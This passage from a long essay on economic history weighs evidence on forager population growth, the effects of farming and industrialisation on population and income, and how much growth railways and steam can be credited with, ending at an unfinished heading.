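Hanson's hunting mode requires steady growth of about 0.0003% a year for two million years. Studies of real foragers give very different rates. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected estimates of two kinds:

| Population | Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
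| Ache | Population estimates, 1930–1970 | 2% |
| Hadza | Several methods | 1.6% |
| Agta | Censuses, 1950–1965 | 1.4% |
| Dobe !Kung | Births and deaths | 0.26% |
| Kuril Islands | Radiocarbon dates, 2,500–2,000 years ago | 0.2% |
| Wyoming and Colorado | Radiocarbon dates, 13,000–6,000 years ago | 0.04% |
| Australia | Radiocarbon dates, last 5,000 years | 0.04% |

None of these rates can have lasted. At 1% a year, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years. Even 0.04% a year, which is more than a hundred times Hanson's rate, would multiply a population by more than 10^50 over 290,000 years.

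Tallavaara and Jørgensen explain the paradox with cycles of growth and collapse. Tax records of Sámi foragers in northern Norway and Finland show their numbers rising by 1 to 3% a year and then falling sharply. One crash, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and came with complaints of hunger and scarce game. When Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population with cycles of 50 to 100 years and then sampled radiocarbon dates from it, the dates showed only the long-term average.

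They conclude that forager populations could not keep growing in the long run unless their environment became more productive. This directly challenges the hunting mode, in which better skills raise the population at a constant rate whatever the climate does. The conclusion seems too strong, since a new tool or a way of cooking a poisonous root can also increase the food people get from the same land. Even so, it makes constant growth an unlikely default. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* describes a compatible proposal, that humans evolved as a colonising species that spread in good times and often crashed.

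Genetic evidence covers earlier periods, but geneticists use it to estimate effective population size, which is usually well below the actual number of people. Effective population size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic variation.

The most dramatic estimate comes from Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. From the genomes of 3,154 living people, they inferred that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for 117,000 years. If so, Hanson's smooth line is badly wrong for this period, since he puts the population at half a million around 750,000 BC.

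Some other evidence seemed to support the bottleneck. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* had already dated a fall in effective population size to about 980,000 years ago, though it assumed the sizes before and after the fall (100,000 and 10,000) and estimated only the date. Muttoni and Kent (2024), in *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa*, connect a bottleneck with a colder climate and a movement of people out of Africa. Few fossils survive from that period, as *Did our ancestors nearly die out?* points out, so they can't easily confirm or refute the bottleneck.

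The genetic evidence for the crash now looks weak. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, noted that the signal appeared in African populations but not in others. All of these populations share the same ancestors from 900,000 years ago, so a real crash should have left a signal in all of them. Hu and colleagues had inferred the crash from a summary of how common each genetic variant is, and very different population histories can produce nearly the same summary.

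Deng and colleagues then ran the same software on a summary of an artificial history with only a mild decline. The software produced an estimate with a severe crash, while two other methods came close to the true history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, also found that a history with the crash fits the data worse than one without it. The bottleneck is therefore probably an artefact.

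*Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reconstructs an effective human population size that rose and fell rather than growing steadily. It declined between two million and 500,000 years ago, recovered by 200,000 years ago and fell again between 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. In that last fall, effective size dropped to 74% of its peak among the ancestors of the Khoisan of southern Africa and to less than 10% among those of Europeans and Asians.

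Curves of past population size estimated from genomes may partly reflect how people were divided into groups. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) finds that modern humans descend from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. *Can genomic analysis actually estimate past population size?* (Bansal and Nichols, 2025) argues that an apparent crash often reflects such subdivision, or a change in a population's range, rather than a fall in numbers. Genetic data are therefore equally weak evidence for and against steady population growth.

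Hanson's rate also depends on when the population reached half a million. He dates that to 750,000 BC, which gives a doubling time of about 220,000 years before that date and about 250,000 after it. Baker puts the population at half a million 30,000 years ago and six million when farming began. On those figures, the population grew very little for most of the period, then doubled about every 5,600 years at the end, 40 times as fast as in Hanson's model. Both sets of figures are guesses.

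Hanson allows for disasters by saying that people's capacity grew smoothly even when they could not use all of it. Evidence of crashes therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but this also makes it very hard to test with population figures. Growth of 0.0003% a year is credible as an average between two uncertain endpoints, but not as a description of how foragers lived and multiplied.

### Better brains or shared culture

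Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote for the same blog in 2008, argued at length about how suddenly machines might overtake people. The rise of humans was an obvious precedent, so they also argued about whether intelligence or culture had caused it.

Hanson thinks that several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible, and that culture produced the rest of the human advantage. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that research on human uniqueness shows no clear difference in brain architecture between people and other primates. He adds that most kinds of innovation consist of many small steps. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.

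Comparisons between animals give him some support. DeLong counts about 16 billion neurons in the human cortex, 6 billion in a chimpanzee's and 1.5 billion in the equivalent part of a crow's brain. Crows seem to match chimpanzees in many tests with a quarter of the neurons, so it seems unlikely that having fewer than three times as many neurons as chimpanzees explains the whole difference between them and us. It is even harder to explain by brains alone why humans went 290,000 years without farms.

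Yudkowsky expects better minds to speed up progress because thinking produces it. He distrusts growth curves as a guide to this effect because every economic statistic comes from societies run by human brains that all work at about the same speed. A curve fitted to such data can't show what a different kind of brain would do. When Hanson asked whether his theory matched past growth rates, Yudkowsky replied that it could predict that growth should speed up at some point, but not by how much.

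This objection is sound for the farming and industrial periods. It applies less well to the hunting mode, because human brains were still growing for most of that time, but the population figures for it are too poor to show the effect.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view comes from chimpanzees, which have some culture. Baker describes groups that fish for termites, crack food open with stones and use leaves as sponges. Mothers pass these skills to their young, yet the skills hardly improve. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to build on these skills since our common ancestor, so time and social learning were not enough without a further change in the brain.

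Hanson agrees that the brain had to change first, so the dispute is about the size of that change. A small improvement can have a huge effect if it lets people learn slightly faster than they forget, because knowledge then starts to accumulate. The effect on output would look the same whether the improvement was a minor adjustment or a new design, so we can't tell from growth figures which it was. Hanson says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

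## Agriculture and industrialisation: more people or richer people

Agriculture and industrialisation are easier to compare with each other than with human intelligence, because there are at least rough estimates of the economy before and after each. De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment can be split into growth in population and growth in output per person.

| Period | Population | Output per person | World output |
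|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1800 | about 225-fold | about 2.1-fold | about 470-fold |
| 1800 to 2000 | about 7-fold | about 8.5-fold | about 59-fold |

Population growth accounted for nearly eight of the nine doublings of output before 1800, but fewer than three of the six after. Farming therefore ranks first by growth in total output, although its period lasted 59 times as long as industry's, and industry ranks first by growth in output per person. By Hanson's multiples, industry ranks first even on total output, because he starts counting farming later, compares industry with what the older modes would have produced, and allows for new goods.

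The 2.1-fold rise in income before 1800 is doubtful, because De Long inferred it from faster population growth. The contrast between the two periods is much more certain. Crawford, in *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer that doesn't depend on ancient data. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. At that rate, income would have been $400 in the 1760s, so growth at the modern rate can't have begun much earlier.

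### How farming multiplied people

*Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* cites an estimate of about six million people just before farming, while De Long's series has four million. Estimates for AD 1 range from 170 to 400 million, so the population grew between 28-fold and 100-fold in roughly the first ten thousand years of farming.

Cemeteries provide evidence independent of these totals. A growing population has proportionally more young people, so a larger share of its dead are young. In cemeteries across the Northern Hemisphere, the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 rises fairly abruptly when people take up farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds the same population growth in radiocarbon dates, and reports that farming sites held two to eight times as many people as foraging sites.

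After the first boom, European populations collapsed in one region after another as deaths caught up with births. According to *A model of long-term population growth*, birth and death rates must have moved back towards balance within a few centuries of the change to farming. Archaeologists have also found long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among foragers as well as farmers. The first crops alone therefore can't explain the 225-fold increase up to 1800, which also required thousands of years of improvements in crops, tools and irrigation, and the spread of farming to new land.

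That spread was slow. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* describes how people in northern China took millennia to domesticate crops and further millennia to rely on them. Farming crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year (estimates range from 0.6 to 1.3), so it took about 3,000 years to cover 3,000 kilometres.

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farming spreading through foragers learning to farm and through farmers moving in. They compared the results with the ancestry of 618 early European farmers. If foragers had often learned from their neighbours, much more forager ancestry would have survived. In the best match, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year. Farming therefore spread through Europe mainly because farmers had more children and needed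 more land, so population growth both resulted from farming and helped it spread.

### The health of early farmers

Nobody recorded the incomes of the first farmers, so the evidence comes from their skeletons, chiefly their height. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found that height fell with the change to farming in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, the usual explanations are a narrower diet, more frequent famine and the diseases of settled life.

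Height also depends on genes, and early European farmers were largely descended from immigrants. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues tried to separate the two influences in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022). They measured the bones of 167 prehistoric Europeans and used DNA from the same people to predict each person's height. Relative to these predictions, the early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

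When the model also allows for each person's wider ancestry, the gap shrinks to 2.8 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. The sample includes only 23 foragers, so the study supports a loss of height but leaves its size uncertain.

*Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample of 3,507 skeletons from seven regions, but had no DNA. Average height was already falling before farming in most regions. In the Levant, where farming began earliest, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, and then height stayed roughly stable. Height was also stable in China. Farming can't have caused a decline that began thousands of years earlier. Its worst effects may have been in places where it arrived suddenly from elsewhere.

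Where height did fall, it recovered slowly. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and finds stunted growth among early farmers, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. Stock and colleagues find that height in Central and Northern Europe rose at about the time the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread there.

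Childhood illness or hunger can also leave grooves in tooth enamel. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites a study in which the frequency of these grooves in the Nile Basin rose from about 40% to 70% when farming arrived. In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) found that childhood bone lesions, a related kind of evidence, predict markers of immune function in living adults.

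Damaged skeletons are hard to interpret. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves unmarked bones, while one who survives it may carry a lesion for life, so a cemetery with many skeletons with lesions can come from the healthier population. Archaeologists call this the osteological paradox, and researchers are still working on it (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *From Optimism to Opportunity*).

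Poverty is only one possible cause of short stature. In the central Mediterranean, population rose sharply when farming began, while height fell to its lowest level. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that women who had children at shorter intervals put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth. If so, part of the lost height resulted from having more children rather than from eating less.

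Judging by the skeletons, farming probably did not make ordinary people better off at first. The skeletons are good evidence that it left people worse off in much of Europe, but not everywhere.

### Ashraf and Galor's test

If farming led to more people rather than richer people, places that had farmed for longer should have become more crowded but no wealthier. Ashraf and Galor tested this prediction for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011).

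They dated the start of farming in the area of each modern country to when most people there began to live by it. They used that date as a stand-in for technology, because societies that farmed earlier usually had better transport, writing and metalwork later. They also measured how suitable each country's land was for crops. They then estimated how strongly the date and the land's suitability predicted population density and income per person, holding constant the country's continent, distance from the equator and access to coasts and rivers.

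Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500. Income estimates existed for only 31 countries, so Ashraf and Galor repeated the density calculation for those 31.

| A 1% increase in | Effect on population density in 1500 | Effect on income per person in 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1.34% | 0.16% |
| Land productivity | 0.58% | 0.04% |

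Both effects on density are statistically significant, but neither effect on income is. The estimates in the first row imply that a country that began farming 8,000 years before the year 2000 had about 2.5 times the population density in 1500 of one that began 4,000 years later, but an income only about 12% higher.

Places that farmed early might have been densely populated for some other reason, such as having more skilled people. To address this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate. More such species made early farming more likely, but should not have affected population density thousands of years later in any other way. When Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in timing that these species predict, their estimate rose to about 2.1% higher density for each 1% more time since farming began, across 96 countries.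 They had too few income figures to do the same for income, so this stronger causal test covers only the density half of the prediction.

The income result is consistent with no effect, but also with a modest benefit. Its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.43%, and at the upper end a country that had farmed for twice as long would have been about 35% richer. When Ashraf and Galor gave populous countries more weight, the estimate for the year 1000 was positive and weakly significant.

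A more serious problem is that the income data come from Maddison, who assumed that incomes before 1500 were near subsistence. This makes it likely that technology will seem to have little effect on incomes in that period. Ashraf and Galor discussed this risk and gave more weight to countries for which Maddison had income estimates in more periods. Their main result held, but reweighting can't add information that the original estimates lacked.

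The densities have the opposite problem, because they rest on the guesses by McEvedy and Jones that Guinnane criticised. If McEvedy and Jones expected long-established farming countries to be crowded, the calculation will partly reproduce that expectation. Ashraf and Galor got similar results with Maddison's population figures, but Newberry notes that those figures also draw on McEvedy and Jones's book.

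The test is therefore weaker than its sample of 147 countries makes it look. Its result still agrees with the evidence from skeletons and from English wages after the plague, which is independent of both sets of figures. Together, the three make a good case that farming increased population far more than it increased incomes.

### British growth before and during industrialisation

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it has some of the best early records. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2012), Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated the output of farming, industry and services for each year and divided the total by population. Their series covers England until 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

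| Period | Growth in output per person | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1270 to 1700 | 0.20% a year | about 2.4-fold |
| 1700 to 1870 | 0.48% a year | about 2.3-fold |

Industrial Britain took 170 years to achieve an increase in income per person that had earlier taken 430. Growth clearly accelerated, but English incomes had already been rising, mostly in two bursts, one after the Black Death and one in the second half of the seventeenth century. The first largely reflects the death of so many people. The second came before the factories and too long after the plague to be explained by it.

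Economists used to think that growth during the classic Industrial Revolution was much faster than later estimates suggest. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by 1.08% a year between 1780 and 1801 and by 1.61% between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts revised these figures in 1985 to 0.35% and 0.52%. The older figures imply that output per person doubled between 1780 and 1831, while the revised ones imply that it rose by about a quarter.

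The main reason for the revision is the weight given to industries such as cotton, which grew very fast from a very small base. British industrial output rose about fiftyfold between 1750 and 1900, according to a Macmillan textbook, while the whole economy grew only about 21-fold between 1700 and 1913 on Maddison's figures. In 1780, most of the economy was still farms, workshops and services that changed slowly.

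Early industrialisation somewhat resembled agriculture, in that population grew faster than output per person. British censuses counted about 10.5 million people in 1801 and 16.3 million in 1831, an increase of 55%, while output per person rose by about 17% on Crafts's figures. Roughly three-quarters of the growth in total output therefore came from having more people. Unlike in earlier centuries, however, income rose while the population was growing this fast. In England around 1300 or 1600, much smaller population growth had pushed wages down.

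Some accounts overstate economic growth. Crawford puts British growth between 1820 and 2019 at about 4% a year, which would have multiplied output about 2,450-fold. But the chart he uses rises from just under $100 billion to just over $2 trillion, which implies a rate closer to 2%.

### Why the change reached world totals so late

Industry spread unevenly. Maddison's estimates of output per person, in 1990 international dollars, show how long much of the world waited.

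| Country | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,710 | 4,920 | 6,940 |
| United States | 1,260 | 5,300 | 9,560 |
| Japan | 670 | 1,390 | 1,920 |
| India | 530 | 670 | 620 |
| China | 600 | 550 | 450 |
| World | 670 | 1,530 | 2,110 |

By 1950, industrialisation had made people richer on average, but little or no richer in the two most populous countries. Income per person had more than tripled worldwide, while it had fallen in China and risen by less than a fifth in India.

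The delay in world totals follows from simple arithmetic. If a country produces a share $s$ of world output and grows at rate $g_1$ while everyone else grows at $g_2$, world output grows at

$$g = s\,g_1 + (1-s)\,g_2.$$

Maddison estimates that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700. If a country of that size sped up from 0.3% growth a year to 1.5% while the rest of the world stayed at 0.3%, world growth would rise only to 0.34%. If no other country followed, the fast-growing one would need about 290 years to produce half of world output.

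Estimates of world output are too imprecise to reveal so small a change. An error of 10% in the total for 1700 alters the growth rate between 1700 and 1820 by 0.08 percentage points, about twice the change in the example. The world figures therefore can't show whether a new kind of growth began in Britain in 1760 or 1800, and dating it requires British records.

World growth averaged about 0.32% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.5% between 1820 and 1950, and 3.7% since, according to Crawford's figures. The fastest growth came two centuries after the first factories, once industry had reached most of the world's people. Someone ranking innovations by world growth rates could easily credit that growth to an invention of the 1940s, even though much of it came from countries adopting older inventions.

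### Muehlhauser's six measures

Measures other than income can also show whether people became better off. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser collected long-run measures of human well-being and of people's power to live as they wish, and plotted six of them from 1000 BC to AD 2000. Roots of Progress quotes his one-line summary of history.

| Measure | What the figures before about 1800 rest on |
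|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | A slowly rising line drawn through scattered regional estimates |
| Output per person | De Long's series, inferred from population growth |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | A line drawn on the view that nearly everyone was poor |
| Energy captured per person | The historian Ian Morris's estimates for the leading societies of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the same societies |
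| Share of people living in a democracy | Zero, because the dataset begins in 1800 |

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, as a sign of general technological power, since a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods. He uses "energy capture" to mean food, fuel and raw materials together.

All six lines are nearly flat for 2,800 years and then rise steeply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy, for instance, may have moved by about 5 years before industrialisation, and then rose by about 36. Muehlhauser also marked wars, plagues, religions and empires on the chart and found that none of them had an effect remotely as large. By his estimates, the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's people, yet world population soon recovered.

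The chart is persuasive evidence that the change was large. Every regional estimate of life expectancy that Muehlhauser found for the ancient and medieval world was below 45 years, so a world average near 70 is a large gain even if the exact earlier figure is uncertain. In *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) questions how abrupt the turn was, but accepts that living conditions improved many times over in a short time.

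The flatness before 1800 is weaker evidence. Muehlhauser based three of the six early lines on a general impression or a missing record. The chart's scale also makes large changes hard to see. De Long's estimates of income fall 38% between 800 BC and 1300, which would have been a catastrophe for those who lived through it, but the fall takes up less than 1% of the height of a chart tall enough to show income in 2000.

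Anything that grows at a constant rate looks flat and then steep on such a chart, so we have to compare growth rates to see whether growth accelerated. In De Long's estimates, incomes grew by about 0.16% a year between 1300 and 1800, 0.8% in the next half-century, 1.6% in the one after that and 2.3% in the twentieth century. His fourfold allowance for new goods adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800, but most of the acceleration remains without it.

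Muehlhauser finds it striking that six measures turn at the same time, when they might have varied independently. But several of them are related, because extreme poverty is low income by definition, people capture energy partly to produce goods, and modern weapons require both energy and wealth. Morris's two measures also describe only the richest societies of each period, and Muehlhauser expects that a world average of energy use would rise less steeply. The six measures amount to perhaps two or three separate pieces of evidence, of which life expectancy is the best.

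He assumes for convenience that industrialisation caused the change, but calls this "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. The lines mostly turn between 1800 and 1880, after the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He suggests that industry took time to spread abroad and to improve ordinary lives where it had already arrived.

The chart begins in 1000 BC, thousands of years after farming did, so it can't show whether farming made a comparable difference. Muehlhauser names agriculture as the best rival to industry but leaves it out for lack of evidence. The available evidence on life expectancy suggests no gain from farming. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* gives foragers a life expectancy of 20 to 40 years, and skeletons from early farming villages in northern Egypt suggest about 21.

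The other limit is that none of the six measures includes population size. Five are averages or shares of the population, and the sixth is a score for whole societies. If farming had raised the number of people a hundredfold and left each life unchanged, the averages and shares would have stayed the same.

### Whether more people counts as a gain

One reason to prefer total output, whatever value one places on extra lives, is that income per person hardly responds to invention in a Malthusian economy. In *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, Collins concludes from Ashraf and Galor's results that there could have been a great deal of technical change in an era of flat incomes. Crawford makes the same case for total output and adds that larger societies built up the knowledge and skills that industry later needed.

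This is a good argument for using total output, or simply population, to measure how much people could do. It doesn't show that they were better off. Crawford also credits farming with what came later, a method that favours whichever innovation is oldest.

People who count a larger population as a gain in itself reason that a life worth living is good for the person who has it, and that two such lives are better than one. Judged only by income per person, the plague was one of the best events in medieval English history, because wages rose after it. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, which suggests that the number of people also matters.

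Those who look only at how well individuals live answer that output matters because it serves people, and that someone who is never born has missed nothing. They can say the plague was bad because it killed people who already existed and wanted to live, without giving any value to population size. They also object to the other view on the grounds that, if enough extra lives can make up for any fall in quality, a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984.

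Judged by how individuals fared, agriculture may well have been a loss for a very long time. Many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and Europe's foragers mostly lost their land to farmers who outnumbered them. Families still had reasons to farm, because an extra field fed their children in a bad year. But population growth used up each gain, so a sensible choice for each family could leave everyone worse off.

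The view that extra lives count doesn't automatically favour farming either. Whether it does depends on how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. Suppose a forager's life scores 100 on some scale of well-being, a farmer's life scores 90, and farming multiplies the population by 225. The table subtracts the minimum score for a worthwhile life from each person's score and adds up the results, taking the forager population as 1.

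| Minimum score | Value of the foraging world | Value of the farming world |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 9,000 |
| 85 | 15 | 1,125 |
| 95 | 5 | −1,125 |

Farming is an enormous gain in the first two rows and an enormous loss in the third. The outcome depends on whether a farmer's life was good enough to be worth adding, and barely on how much worse off farmers were than foragers. Neither bones nor output figures can show whether such a life was worth adding. Anyone who ranks innovations by world output in effect assumes that it was, because every extra person who produces anything raises the total, however poor they are.

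Industrialisation raises much less of a problem. It multiplied the population by seven and income per person by more than eight, and it lengthened lives, so it counts as a gain on both views. It is less clear how much the extra income raised happiness. Muehlhauser found no long-run record of how people felt, and he notes that people get used to their circumstances, so happiness may have risen far less than income. But people who now live in conditions like those before industry report much lower well-being than most, which makes it unlikely that people in the past had got used to hunger and the deaths of their children.

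## How much growth can be credited to a single innovation

World output grew about 59-fold between 1800 and 2000, but that figure doesn't show how much of the growth was caused by steam engines, factories and railways. To credit an innovation with growth, we need to know what output would have been without it.

Between 1841 and 1850, the length of US railways grew by 160%, lumber production by 150% and pig iron production by 100%. Trains later took most of the country's freight from canals and riverboats. Many historians concluded that the economy could not have grown so fast without railways. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, the economic historian Robert Fogel (1962) objected that the evidence showed only that railways and the economy had grown together.

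The fact that railways replaced canals is weak evidence that railways added much to economic growth. In Fogel's example, a Chicago merchant makes nine cents' profit on a bushel of wheat worth 90 cents. If shipping by rail saves two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, which is reason enough to stop using boats. But if every long-distance wheat shipment switched to rail, the country would save only $3.3 million a year, in an economy that produced $12 billion.

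Agriculture and industrialisation are harder to test than railways because each consists of thousands of innovations. Crawford (2022) points out that many early industrial inventions did not need steam. Water drove the first spinning machines, horses pulled the mechanical reaper, and Josiah Wedgwood made pottery more efficiently by reorganising the work. Crawford infers that some deeper change in thinking lay behind them all. Reamer traces the preconditions of industry back to Hindu-Arabic numerals, double-entry bookkeeping and the Irish monks who first put spaces between words. It is hard even to describe a world that lacks the whole set of innovations but is otherwise unchanged, so economists have mostly tested individual ones.

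### Fogel's America without railways

Fogel measured the social saving of railways, which is the extra cost of doing without them and using the next best alternative. For any innovation,

$$\text{social saving} = (c_0 - c_1)\,Q_1.$$

Here $c_0$ is the cost per unit using the old method, $c_1$ is the cost per unit using the new one, and $Q_1$ is the quantity people use after the innovation. In an example from *Social Savings* (Leunig, 2010), a million people get something for $8 instead of $10, so the social saving is $2 million.

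Fogel began with the grain and meat shipped in 1890 from the big Midwestern markets to the cities of the East and South. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile and trains less than one cent. If wagons had been the only alternative to railways, hauling 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat 900 miles would have cost an extra $2.86 billion. With livestock and road-building included, Fogel put the total at about $4 billion, or a third of national output.

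But all of those Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and freight rates were lower per mile by boat than by train. Based on these rates alone, shipping by water would have been cheaper, even though the routes were longer. Fogel then added the costs that the rates didn't include.

| Item | Extra cost of using water in 1890 |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −$38 million |
| Lost cargo | $6 million |
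| Moving goods between vessels | $16 million |
| Larger stocks of food | $48 million |
| Wagons to cities away from water | $20 million |
| Canals and river works paid for by taxes | $18 million |
| Total | $70 million |

The largest item in Fogel's estimate is the cost of slow boats and frozen canals. He assumed that boats took a month longer than trains and that ice closed the water routes for five months a year. Eastern cities would then have needed to store half a year's shipments, so he included the cost of storage and 6% interest on the value of the food.

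The total of $70 million is about 0.6% of output. If trains had carried everything for free, the total would have risen only to 1.3% of output.

Railways saved more on short trips between farms and local markets, where the alternative was often a wagon. In a review of Fogel's 1964 book, the economic historian Lance Davis gives this saving as 2.1% of output, which brings the total for farm goods to 2.7%. Fogel also used detailed maps to plan 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth building if there had been no railways. With these canals and better roads, the saving on farm goods falls to about 1.8%. His upper estimate for all freight, excluding passengers, was 4.7%.

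Davis sums up the finding by saying that without railways, Americans would have reached their income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. This three-month delay is too short. Fogel calculated a delay of about three months for a loss of 1% of output, so by the same arithmetic a loss of 2.7% means a delay of about eight months, and a loss of 4.7% about fourteen.

### Spillovers and scale

Fogel's method can overstate the benefit because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. They would have shipped less, so the higher price would have hurt them less than the method implies. The error is largest when an innovation makes something far cheaper. Rail travel in England and Wales cost at most an eighth as much as travel by stagecoach, and many of the journeys happened only because they were cheap. Leunig calculates that the method would overstate the value of those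 journeys in 1865 by a factor of 4.5. The bias suited Fogel, who wanted to show that railways were dispensable even on a generous estimate.

Other critics doubted that canals could have carried so much extra traffic at the same cost. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel replied that if his imaginary canals had cost twice as much to build, the saving on farm goods would have risen only from 1.8% to 1.9% of output.

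The objection that cheap transport changes the rest of the economy is harder to answer. The economic historian Paul David argued that railways let factories sell to larger markets and cut their costs by producing more, which could make the true benefit ten times Fogel's estimate. David named no industries where this had happened, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example. Its 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and would have been of little use without fast, reliable delivery.

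Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, found in census records from the second half of the nineteenth century that manufacturers in a typical county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of goods they sold. If cheap transport leads them to make another dollar's worth, the country gains about 20 cents in addition to the saving on freight. Fogel's method leaves this gain out because it assumes that an extra dollar of goods costs a dollar to make.

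With the US population held fixed, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that this effect was worth 5.5% of output in 1890. Adding Fogel's 2.7% gives a total of 8.2%, about three times his figure. If people could instead have stayed away from a poorer America, the estimated loss from this effect rises to 27%, with a population 66% smaller. In a third scenario, where the country lacks its immigrants and their American-born children, the loss is 14%.

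The larger figures are poor guides to the effect on world output, because someone who never left Germany or Ireland for America would still have produced something at home. The estimates also assume that farming has the same gap between costs and sales as manufacturing. Without that assumption, the estimated loss falls from 27% to 16.5%.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's work weakens Fogel's case that canals were a good substitute for railways, because it finds that the extra canals he proposed would have prevented only 12% of the loss. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) found much the same for farmland, which would have lost 64% of its value without railways. The extra canals would have prevented 13% of that loss. Railways were therefore probably worth several times Fogel's estimate, but far less than the whole of American growth.

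### Crafts's estimates for steam

Growth accounting starts from actual growth and divides it among its sources:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} + s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L} + \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

The terms are the growth rates of output $Y$, capital $K$ and labour $L$. The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that capital and labour earn. If capital earns 40% of income and grows by 2% a year, it contributes 0.8 percentage points to growth. The last term is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain.

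*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) separates steam engines and railways from Britain's other capital. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, stationary steam engines accounted for about 1.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.06 percentage points a year. Steam power also became cheaper, which saved 1.2% of output over the twenty years and adds another 0.06 points a year. The table gives the results for the whole period, in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

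| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam made its largest contribution 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Over the full 150 years, steam raised output per worker by only about 23%. Maddison estimates that British income per person nearly tripled between 1820 and 1913 alone.

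Steam's early contributions to growth were tiny because Britain had few engines. In 1800, steam supplied 35,000 horsepower and water 120,000. Steam did not match water until about 1830, when engines made up roughly 1.5% of the country's capital. Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as the older Newcomen design, but water was still cheaper for many purposes. High-pressure engines more than halved coal use again, but textile mills could not run them economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

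Crafts warns that growth accounting does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam. Investors would have spent some of the money they put into steam on water wheels or canals instead. Leunig notes that growth accounting in effect treats that money as if it would have lain idle, which overstates steam's importance. But the estimates also leave out any gains that steam brought to other industries, and so understate it.

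### General-purpose technologies

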